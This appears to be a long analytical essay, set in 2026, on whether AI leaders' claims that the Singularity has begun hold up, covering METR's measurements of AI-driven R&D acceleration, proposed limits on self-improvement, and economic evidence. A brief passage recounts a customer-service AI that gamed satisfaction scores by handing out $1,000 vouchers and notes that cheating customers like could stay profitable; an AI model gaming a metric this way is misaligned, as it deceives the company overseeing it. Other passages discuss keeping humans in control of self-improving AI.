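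Altman's 2025 essay had put the world past the event horizon that June, and in July 2026 he said the Singularity had begun, but in December he said we were on the eve of it, even though the evidence had become stronger. He was also inconsistent within the December conversation. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), a Chinese translation of most of it, he remarks that the oddest thing about living through the Singularity so far is its effect on one's sense of time.

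He seems to use "the singularity" loosely, so neither statement should count as a measurement. The two could be reconciled if the term meant the whole exponential curve in July and, in December, only the part that AI will drive by itself. In December he did describe full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed, but he never explained a change in meaning.

| Speaker | Has it begun? | What the word meant |
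|---|---|---|
| Musk, January | Yes | A point of no return, like an event horizon, as AI grows exponentially and surpasses people |
| Altman, July | Yes | An exponential with no single take-off point, now in a decisive period |
| Hassabis, by August | Only the approach | Something higher up, with AGI in reach but not here |
| Stripe's founders, August | Yes, on 1 January | A large bend in long-run trends, such as the founding of companies |
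| Clark, October | Yes, this year | AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up |
| Altman, December | Not quite | Models that invent what people could not, with full self-improvement still to come |

Stripe's founders could be right even if Musk and Clark were both wrong, because a rush of new companies doesn't require a superhuman machine. Dario Amodei avoided the word "Singularity" and preferred to speak of "the AI exponential", Axios reported.

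### The word in the news and in politics

Journalists had to supply their own definitions, and these did not match either. In August, Axios called the Singularity the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Kahn's November article in Fortune defined it as a turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, a December article in Newsweek (Sanders, 2026), described it as the point where AI advances so fast that it "transcends human control and comprehension". Programmers who use AI to build the next AI might already meet Axios's definition, but Newsweek's would require them to have lost control of it.

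The tone had also changed since 2023, when an Axios writer rated the threat "Minimal". The August article took the leaders' claims seriously, but noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the enormous computing centres, and that even a fast intelligence explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to reach daily life. Kahn thought that whether we are in the Singularity "may be a matter of interpretation", but that nobody could dispute the speed of change or AI's part in it. He described a sense of vertigo, which is closer to how the mathematicians felt than to the Collisons' cheerful letter.

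By December the word "Singularity" had reached the political press. RealClearPolitics' *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?* (2026) appears on a page of links where, within three days, the site's editors had listed Musk on a political talk show under the title "The Singularity, the End of Labor and the Arrival of Robots" and Altman under "This Is The Singularity", although in the clip Altman says we are on the eve of it. The same list had Barack Obama telling the journalist Ezra Klein that the warnings about AI were not a "ruse", because Musk had asked to see him about the danger as early as 2015. Obama's recollection is evidence that Musk's fear predates his AI company, but not that the fear is justified.

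### The same people ask for limits

Three days after Altman's July podcast, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which would take over their own work. This request was narrower than the 2023 call for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted governments to have a working way to slow development before they needed it, but did not ask anyone to stop on a given date.

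Amodei's demands grew as the year went on. In June he told ABC News that the government should have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe AI. In September he called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. His November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined a law for the leading laboratories, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training as well as deployment. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

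The waiting period is aimed at Good's loop. If each generation of AI shortens the time to the next, the doublings can get closer and closer together as they approach a single date. A fixed delay prevents this by setting a minimum time between generations. A 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, however clever the models become. It doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. A company could also try to avoid the wait by improving a model in many small stages, none of which counts as "much stronger", so the rule would depend on how the law defined that phrase.

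OpenAI had started further from supporting regulation. Its April paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", proposed rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day to prepare for superintelligence. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) thought such ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In the July podcast, Altman called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and named AI authoritarianism as the greatest current risk. He argued that people had lost in the long run every time they had traded freedom for safety.

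On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a company passes each new threshold of ability. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) identified their main reason, an unusual one, as the concern that even an AI whose goals match ours perfectly might be beyond our control if it is far beyond our understanding.

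Altman repeated this on the podcast a week later. He wanted a limit low enough that people could still understand what was happening and make good predictions about the future. Although he had welcomed the Singularity's arrival in July, this limit would in effect stop short of the Singularity as Vinge described it. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because people may also become smarter, either by learning from machines or through changes to the brain. He called himself a natural-born accelerationist and said he regretted the conclusion, but his confidence that someone could start full recursive self-improvement without harming people was "not super-high".

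OpenAI suggested tracking a number called perplexity to tell when a model had reached the limit. Perplexity usually means e raised to the power of the model's loss. A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 gives a perplexity of about 5.6. Perplexity falls smoothly as models improve, so it is a reasonable way to show outsiders how quickly they are improving. It is much less useful as a ceiling, because it doesn't show whether a model can design a virus or deceive its makers, and the phrase "relative to people" requires a comparison that perplexity alone doesn't provide. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary by a Canadian specialist in online learning, calls the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes has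 a point, because the principles currently give no figure and name no enforcer.

Altman and Amodei also disagreed about method. Amodei had just proposed that companies release a model to the public before using it to train others, so that outsiders would see what was coming. Altman shared the aim but thought common limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement mattered more. One of the podcast's hosts surprised Altman by agreeing about the danger. The host was a colleague of Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm behind the podcast and wrote the accelerationist manifesto of 2023. According to 凤凰网, the host said that he too was an accelerationist by nature but was somewhat worried by the pace, because with every earlier technology since fire, people had had time to repair the harm.

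His example was encryption. The day before the episode came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data on the internet. Sanders reported that American officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the work that had impressed mathematicians in the summer had become a security problem by the winter. No one has proved that the codes in use are unbreakable, and people trust them largely because nobody has been clever enough to break them. A machine that is better at mathematics than people weakens that assurance even if it is never used in an attack.

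Axios reported in December ("AI leaders beg") that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had rejected Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". The term describes companies shaping regulation to their own advantage, usually by supporting rules that cost them little but would ruin smaller rivals. The charge has some merit, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators far more easily than a new one can, and Amodei's company would have a lot of influence over how the standards were written.

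The details of the plan fit the accusation of regulatory capture less well. Its rules apply to the leading laboratories, and the wait of 60 to 90 days would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, which at the time was arguably Anthropic. More than a thousand employees of several competing firms had also asked for something similar, without the involvement of the firms' lobbyists. Even if the accusation is true, the plan could still be a good one, and AI that improves itself could still be dangerous. But the accusation does give legislators a reason to write the thresholds themselves instead of taking them from the companies.

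## Do the claims of 2026 fit any definition of the Singularity?

The leaders who announced the Singularity in 2026 did not all mean the same thing by it, so nobody can confirm or refute their claims together. Good's feedback loop is the easiest definition to check. The loop would appear first inside AI companies, and in August 2026 Anthropic let staff from METR, which measures time horizons, look for it there.

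### Two years of progress in one

METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

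In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The news agency AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks.

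The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR found had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

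Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because only the unreleased models rule out another explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone can be explained by a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise steady progress.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR told readers where its conclusions depended on the removed material and admitted that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Public evidence reasonably supports the doubling in pace, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

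Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gave a reason to think the 80% is too high. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also use computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas will want to give them more chips. Tadepalli used a model in which

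software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain in proportional terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli concluded that AI's own share of the acceleration was below half. AI might have prompted Anthropic to buy the extra chips, but progress would then have depended on the company being able to buy them.

### How much of the work does Claude do?

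Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double overall progress, researchers must speed up their own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. Suppose better algorithms and larger training runs used to contribute equally to progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised her estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about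 twelve times.

Cotra compared a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many people. Her estimate would be lower if Tadepalli is right about research computing, since extra experiments would account for part of the speedup.

A more widely quoted claim is that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. AP's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) traces the figure to an account Anthropic published in mid-September, so the company was measuring its own work. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising. Anthropic's charts show the share rising, and people have extrapolated from them. One forecaster Mowshowitz quotes expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

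The 26% cannot account for the acceleration by itself. If every step took equal time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast, so most of the gain must come from steps that people still lead with Claude's help, or from experiments that nobody had time to run before.

Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed how much faster Anthropic's researchers really work, given the large rise in their code output. A reader of his analysis considered researchers who spend half their time coding and half on other work, with every project needing both in fixed proportion. Even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, so their useful code could at most double. An eightfold or tenfold rise means they have changed how they work, or that some of the new code would not have been worth writing before.

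Anthropic's safety policy also sets a formal threshold for acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI's research work is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

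In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the amended filing of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations and overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the claim is partly a forecast. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so they are more careful in filings than in podcast interviews. But lawyers like to disclose risks early, and a product that improves itself would attract some investors. METR's measurements are better evidence than the filing.

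### What a time horizon measures

METR's other main evidence is its series of time horizons. To measure one, METR asks skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds four times in five at tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

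*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year. The doubling time has also shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The November figure is about 110 days.

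Good's loop would produce a shrinking doubling time, but a change of method can produce one too. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined and traced it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Two straight lines, one for each kind of model, fitted those three measures best. Developers can switch to reasoning models only once, so the gain from switching need not lead to another.

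The exact length of a horizon is also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

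A harder objection is that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons that forecasters infer from the models' test scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would mean a delay of only about eighteen months, because that is about five doublings at the current pace. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October. If it continues to widen, benchmark trends will be of little use for predicting when AI can run a laboratory.

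*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports results from METR's new tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, but on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. As with the reasoning models of 2024, progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at all intellectual activities, so no model of 2026 qualifies.

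### Why a doubling is not yet an explosion

In the growth formula from the start of this history, the growth rate of x is k·x^a. The doubling METR found has two possible explanations, and a single doubling is not enough to distinguish between them. One is that k doubled, as it would if the whole field adopted a better training method. Progress would then still be exponential, at twice the old rate. The other is that a is above zero and the rate rose because x did. If a tenfold increase in x doubled the rate, a is about 0.3, and the next tenfold increase will double the rate again. Cotra's post concludes that if the acceleration compounds like this, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

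Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the loop into three steps. Better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must produce more research even when chips are scarce, and the research must make the models better again. He thought the METR results made the first step look much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models had brought a large increase in labour. He thought the third step looked only slightly stronger.

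The second link is still the weakest. On the most pessimistic view of chip shortages, extra labour should have achieved almost nothing while computing power grew at its old rate. Davidson considered that view refuted. A shortage might still stop progress later, and some algorithms may work only at a scale nobody has reached yet. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Davidson took the results as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research and only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow, and both conclusions seem right.

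An experiment could settle much of this. A company would have to keep its stock of chips constant, let AI choose and run the experiments, and measure how long each doubling of software quality took. If several doublings in a row each took less time than the one before, the ratio r would be above 1 and the loop would be sustaining itself. No company has an incentive to stop buying chips for a year, so outsiders will probably have to estimate r from messier data. METR staff had also set a rougher test in advance. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked about a threefold increase in the pace of progress, which they thought might show that AI was transforming research. METR's central estimate is lower than that, though a threefold increase would not have surprised it.

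Richard Socher, a computer scientist whose startup Recursive has raised $650 million to automate AI research, thinks physical limits will keep self-improving AI under control. People worry about a factory in which robots build robots, he told a Fortune conference in December, but "have you heard of this thing called the supply chain?" *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his other main argument, that self-improvement is a matter of degree and always needs computing power. He adds that people choose the AI's goals and rewards, and that a company will turn off an AI that works against its wishes, even after spending billions on it.

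The supply chain is a strong reason to doubt that robots will multiply within months. It does not apply to a software explosion, which by definition needs no new chips, and METR's data are about software. The better objection there is the need for computing power, which is again Davidson's second link. Socher's argument from profit is weaker. A company will switch off an AI that visibly fails, such as the one he described that raised customer satisfaction by giving callers $1,000 vouchers. That was easy to notice because it cost money, but an AI that cheated in ways customers liked would be profitable, at least for a while. Lichtenberg noted that the argument also assumes somebody can still turn the AI off, and Socher has a commercial reason to find his own product safe. But if self-improvement is a matter of degree, as he says, it is also hard to defend the claim that the Singularity began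 on a particular day.

### Has the future become harder to predict?

Vinge called the Singularity "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", a phrase Kahn quotes in his Fortune article. One way to test whether the claims of 2026 fit this definition is to see how badly careful forecasters have done.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra estimated that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because its test had so few long tasks left. In March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January forecast was already much too conservative, and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November result was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks had become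 harder, but her January forecast seems to have been more accurate than her March one.

Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speedup of only 15% to 30% in 2026, when METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 100%. A year earlier he had erred in the opposite direction, thinking that models might plausibly reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached a little over two. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again within two years.

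These errors are large, but they fall short of the loss of predictability Vinge described, in which the errors in forecasts made a fixed time ahead, say one year, would keep growing until old trends were no better than guesses. People have always been bad at predicting recessions and elections, so an ordinary failure of prediction is not evidence of such a loss. In 2026, extending METR's trend line would have worked well for programming, and expecting homes, schools and hospitals to work much as they had in 2025 would have worked even better. Mathematics is the exception, because few people working on the Riemann hypothesis in January expected a proof by November.

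Vinge's claim was also conditional. He expected the wall to appear once greater-than-human intelligence existed, and AI in 2026 exceeds human intelligence in some fields but not in others. His range of 2005 to 2030, which Smith (2026) cites in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has four years left. In another talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge imagined that slower progress would give people time to rewrite a century of bad software. That scenario doesn't match 2026 either, because progress has not slowed and AI agents write much of the software.

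Jack Clark's looser definition, that AI advances science until people struggle to keep up, comes closest to being met. Mathematicians have struggled to keep up since OpenAI posted its papers in October. In medicine, people still wait for trials, and doctors can read the results as fast as they arrive.

### People and machines

Kurzweil's Singularity requires people to merge with their machines, and there is little evidence of this so far. Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The patient, who was paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 16 million of the roughly 16 billion nerve cells in the human cortex. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported in Nature that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute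 on a screen, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

These devices restore abilities that people have lost. None increases a healthy brain's ability to think, let alone by a factor of millions, as Kurzweil expects by 2045. Kahn notes that Musk and Altman have both said that people will eventually need to merge with computers, because they see it as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. If they are right, the slow progress of implants is a problem, because AI is improving far faster.

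A mathematician who works all day with an AI model has arguably become part of a more capable system, and Vinge counted a very close interface between user and computer as one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil meant a more physical union of people and machines. He predicted the Singularity for 2045, so the events of 2026 cannot refute him, but they do not support the claim that his Singularity has begun.

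### New firms and old growth rates

Stripe's founders based their claim on business figures, some of which Kahn obtained. From January, the number of companies formed through Atlas, a Stripe service for setting up Delaware corporations, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, the largest jump in its history. The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage.

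Stripe serves internet businesses, the businesses most likely to use AI, and it may also have taken customers from competitors. Wider figures show a smaller change. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found in US Census Bureau data that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. The institute credited AI agents that let one person do the work of several employees. That is plausible and fits the contrast between one-person and larger firms, but people also start businesses when they cannot find a job. A one-person company adds little to national output unless it grows.

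National statistics show almost no acceleration in growth yet. Liang Jie (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese commentary on AI and employment, lists China's growth as 5.2% in 2023 and 5.0% in each of the next two years, with slightly less expected for 2026, and sees no real change in American growth either. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and the internet. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his journal article, explains this by comparing the economy to a chain whose weak links, the tasks machines cannot yet do, limit the value of the tasks they can. Jones, who has since joined Anthropic, expects growth to pass 5% a year only if AI eventually removes nearly all of these weak links.

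Flat productivity statistics are weaker evidence than they look, because they can lag behind a new technology. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and their effect appeared there in the mid-1990s. But Nordhaus's test for an economic singularity depends on economic statistics. It requires productivity to accelerate and almost all income to go to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios in which workers start with 60% of income. In the most extreme, where growth reaches 15% a year, their share is still 45% in 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

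### The economists' case against runaway growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but doubt that this will bring economic growth of 10% a year within the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest thinking first about how much richer people will be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as large after ten years.

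Moll and Imas agree that economic theory permits such growth. In the usual model, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, and output is simply proportional to the stock of machines. Growth is then

g = s·A − d

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out. Take an economy that invests 30% of its output, gets 50 cents a year from each dollar of machines and loses 5% of them to wear. It grows by 10% a year without a single new invention.

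Moll and Imas list what else must be true to turn this into a forecast. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the automated goods, customers must have the money to buy them, and companies must want to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and automated research must keep technology advancing rapidly.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. A sector's contribution to growth is its growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. Suppose AI services make up 10% of spending and grow by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 6.8%. If the services become so cheap that they make up only 2% of spending, and people spend the savings on housing, care and other things that machines have not made cheap, total growth falls to about 3%, although the technology is improving as fast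 as before.

This is a convincing argument about the next decade, and METR's evidence supports only the last of the conditions. The argument does not rule out AI research speeding itself up, and Moll and Imas do not claim that it does. A laboratory could build a superintelligence while the economy grew by 4%. Their bet on this view is also easier to win than their argument suggests. They win if American growth per person stays below 15% in every year through 2033, so growth of 12% would disprove their article but still win them the bet. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides disagree because they start with different beliefs, since they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

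The Australian economist John Quiggin thought he had already answered this question in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), published two days after Clark told the IMF that the Singularity was here, reprints that review, first posted as *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). People whose lives centre on computers had seen extraordinary progress, he wrote, but elsewhere it had slowed to a crawl. Anyone could download shelves of books in minutes, yet the American publisher had taken six weeks to get Kurzweil's book to him, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's time. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation before, and he saw nothing in recent biotechnology to compare with penicillin or the Pill.

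Twenty-one years later, that contrast is still the best short description of the evidence. Moll and Imas make the same point when they suggest that AI insiders mistake their own surroundings for the economy. Quiggin's predictions about computing have been less accurate. He reported that the industry saw a way to increase computing power perhaps a hundredfold, but Kurzweil later put the increase at 11,200-fold per dollar. The new subtitle, which puts superhuman AI 20 years away "like fusion power", appeared after AI had proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

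In a second post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he argued that the economic outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, e, which measures how much more computing people use as it becomes cheaper. If the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, total spending on computing is multiplied by p^(1−e). When the price falls by 99%, spending rises to two and a half times its old level if e is 1.2, and falls by 60% if e is 0.8. For decades e has been close to 1, so computing's share of the economy has stayed about the same. If e is above 1, AI could in time take over the economy. If e is below 1, AI would transform fields such as programming and mathematics but not most others, and its investors would lose most of their money. Quiggin thought the second outcome slightly more plausible but wrote that "no one can tell for sure".

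That is a fair summary of the economics, but an AI that can do a surgeon's or a builder's job would change e, because people would have more uses for computing. The past value of e reflects demand for computers that could not do such work.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | What would meet it | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | AI far better than anyone at all intellectual work | Far ahead in much of mathematics, but METR's staff found none of its proposed evaluations useful | Not met |
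| Good's feedback loop | With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, with more chips and with people still directing the work | Perhaps beginning, not shown |
| Vinge's loss of predictability | Forecast errors grow until past trends are no better than guesses | Large errors in both directions, but trends still useful outside mathematics | Not met |
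| Clark's overwhelming pace of science | Experts cannot keep up with AI's results | True in parts of mathematics since October, not in medicine | Met in one field |
| Kurzweil's merger | Devices that greatly extend what a healthy brain can do | Implants that let a few paralysed people use computers or communicate | Not met, and not due until 2045 |
| Economic singularity | Productivity accelerates and nearly all income goes to capital | Growth close to its old rate, with workers still receiving more than half of income | Not met |
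| Stripe's bend in long-run trends | A lasting break in the rate at which people start companies | Sign-ups to Stripe up 50%, and one-person American firms up 20% | Met so far, but a much weaker claim than the others |

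## How far the idea spread: forums, searches, news coverage and surveys

Company leaders and journalists used the word "singularity" far more freely in 2026 than in 2019, but this does not show how many other people used it or what they believed. The longest record of popular interest is the membership of r/singularity, a Reddit forum about the technological Singularity. Membership grew more than seventyfold, mostly in 2023 and 2024, before AI company leaders announced that the Singularity had begun. Belief is harder to measure, but AI researchers' opinion of Good's argument barely changed between 2016 and 2023, and many Americans worry about AI while doubting that it will ever surpass human intelligence.

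### From 54,000 members to four million

The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, lists how many members r/singularity gained in most years since 2013. Adding up these gains gives approximate membership totals. The January 2026 total is a direct count from Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a page that compares Reddit forums.

| Date | Members | Gained during the year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 54,000 | 17,000 |
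| End of 2020 | 87,000 | 33,000 |
| End of 2021 | 129,000 | 42,000 |
| End of 2023 | 1.7 million | 1.6 million |
| End of 2024 | 3.5 million | 1.8 million |
| January 2026 | 3.8 million | 342,000 in 2025 |
| November 2026 | 4.0 million | 223,000 so far |

GPT-3 impressed specialists in 2020, but the forum gained only 75,000 members in 2020 and 2021 combined. The Hive Index lists about twenty times as many new members for 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. It has no figure for 2022, so some of that growth may belong to the year before. A count of about 2.3 million members in the spring of 2024 fits the index's figures well.

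Growth then slowed sharply, from about 150,000 new members a month in 2024 to about 20,000 a month in 2026. So far, the membership curve looks more like an S-curve than an exponential. In July 2026, when Altman said we were in the Singularity, the forum gained 21,000 members. It gained 14,000 in August, its worst month of the year, and 39,000 in September, its best, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. A few monthly figures are weak evidence, but the leaders' announcements do not seem to have attracted many new members.

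Membership is also a poor measure of interest. Joining takes one click, and people who lose interest seldom leave. Reddit recommends forums to new users and shows people posts from forums they have not joined, so a change in its recommendations can bring in many members who never looked for the subject. Reddit used to subscribe new users automatically to r/Futurology, a forum about the future in general, which still has several times as many members as r/singularity. Yet *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a student project, counted about 900,000 comments on r/Futurology between June 2023 and July 2024, compared with nearly 1.2 million on r/singularity.

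That is about 2,700 comments a day on r/singularity, or fewer than two for every thousand members, so the active group was far smaller than the total membership. Posts there still drew more discussion than those on r/ChatGPT, a forum for users of the chatbot, with an average of 31 comments each compared with 12.

Much of the conversation is not about the Singularity. The Hive Index shows a keyword analysis, apparently made for marketers, of a small sample of posts from one month in late 2026. "AI" came first with 21 posts, followed by "hate", "tired" and "worst". "Singularity" came fifth with eight. Twenty posts were labelled as jokes.

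### Searches and newspapers

Searches for a phrase usually reflect interest in it more directly than forum membership does, because people join forums for many reasons. Exploding Topics, a company that sells data on search trends, estimated that "AI singularity" received 9,900 searches a month in November 2025 and 8,100 in August 2026. It reported growth of 5,100% alongside the first figure, which implies a starting point of only about 190 monthly searches. The estimates cover a single phrase, so they don't show whether searches for "AGI" or "superintelligence" grew faster. They suggest that interest in "AI singularity" was no higher after eight months in which Musk, Altman and others had used the word "singularity" in public.

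Far more people searched for AI products than for the singularity. According to Search Engine Land, Google's chatbot Gemini topped the company's worldwide list of trending searches for 2025, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek came sixth. The terms "singularity", "AGI" and "superintelligence" did not make the top ten, worldwide or in the United States. On Google Trends' page about American searches on AI, the most popular searches beginning "best AI for" end in coding, writing, maths, image generation and writing essays.

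The largest newspaper study is by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles that mentioned AI or related terms, published between January 2018 and June 2024, and 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their software mapped each word to a point, placing words used in similar ways close together, and then searched for clusters. The researchers treated these clusters as the building blocks of public talk about AI.

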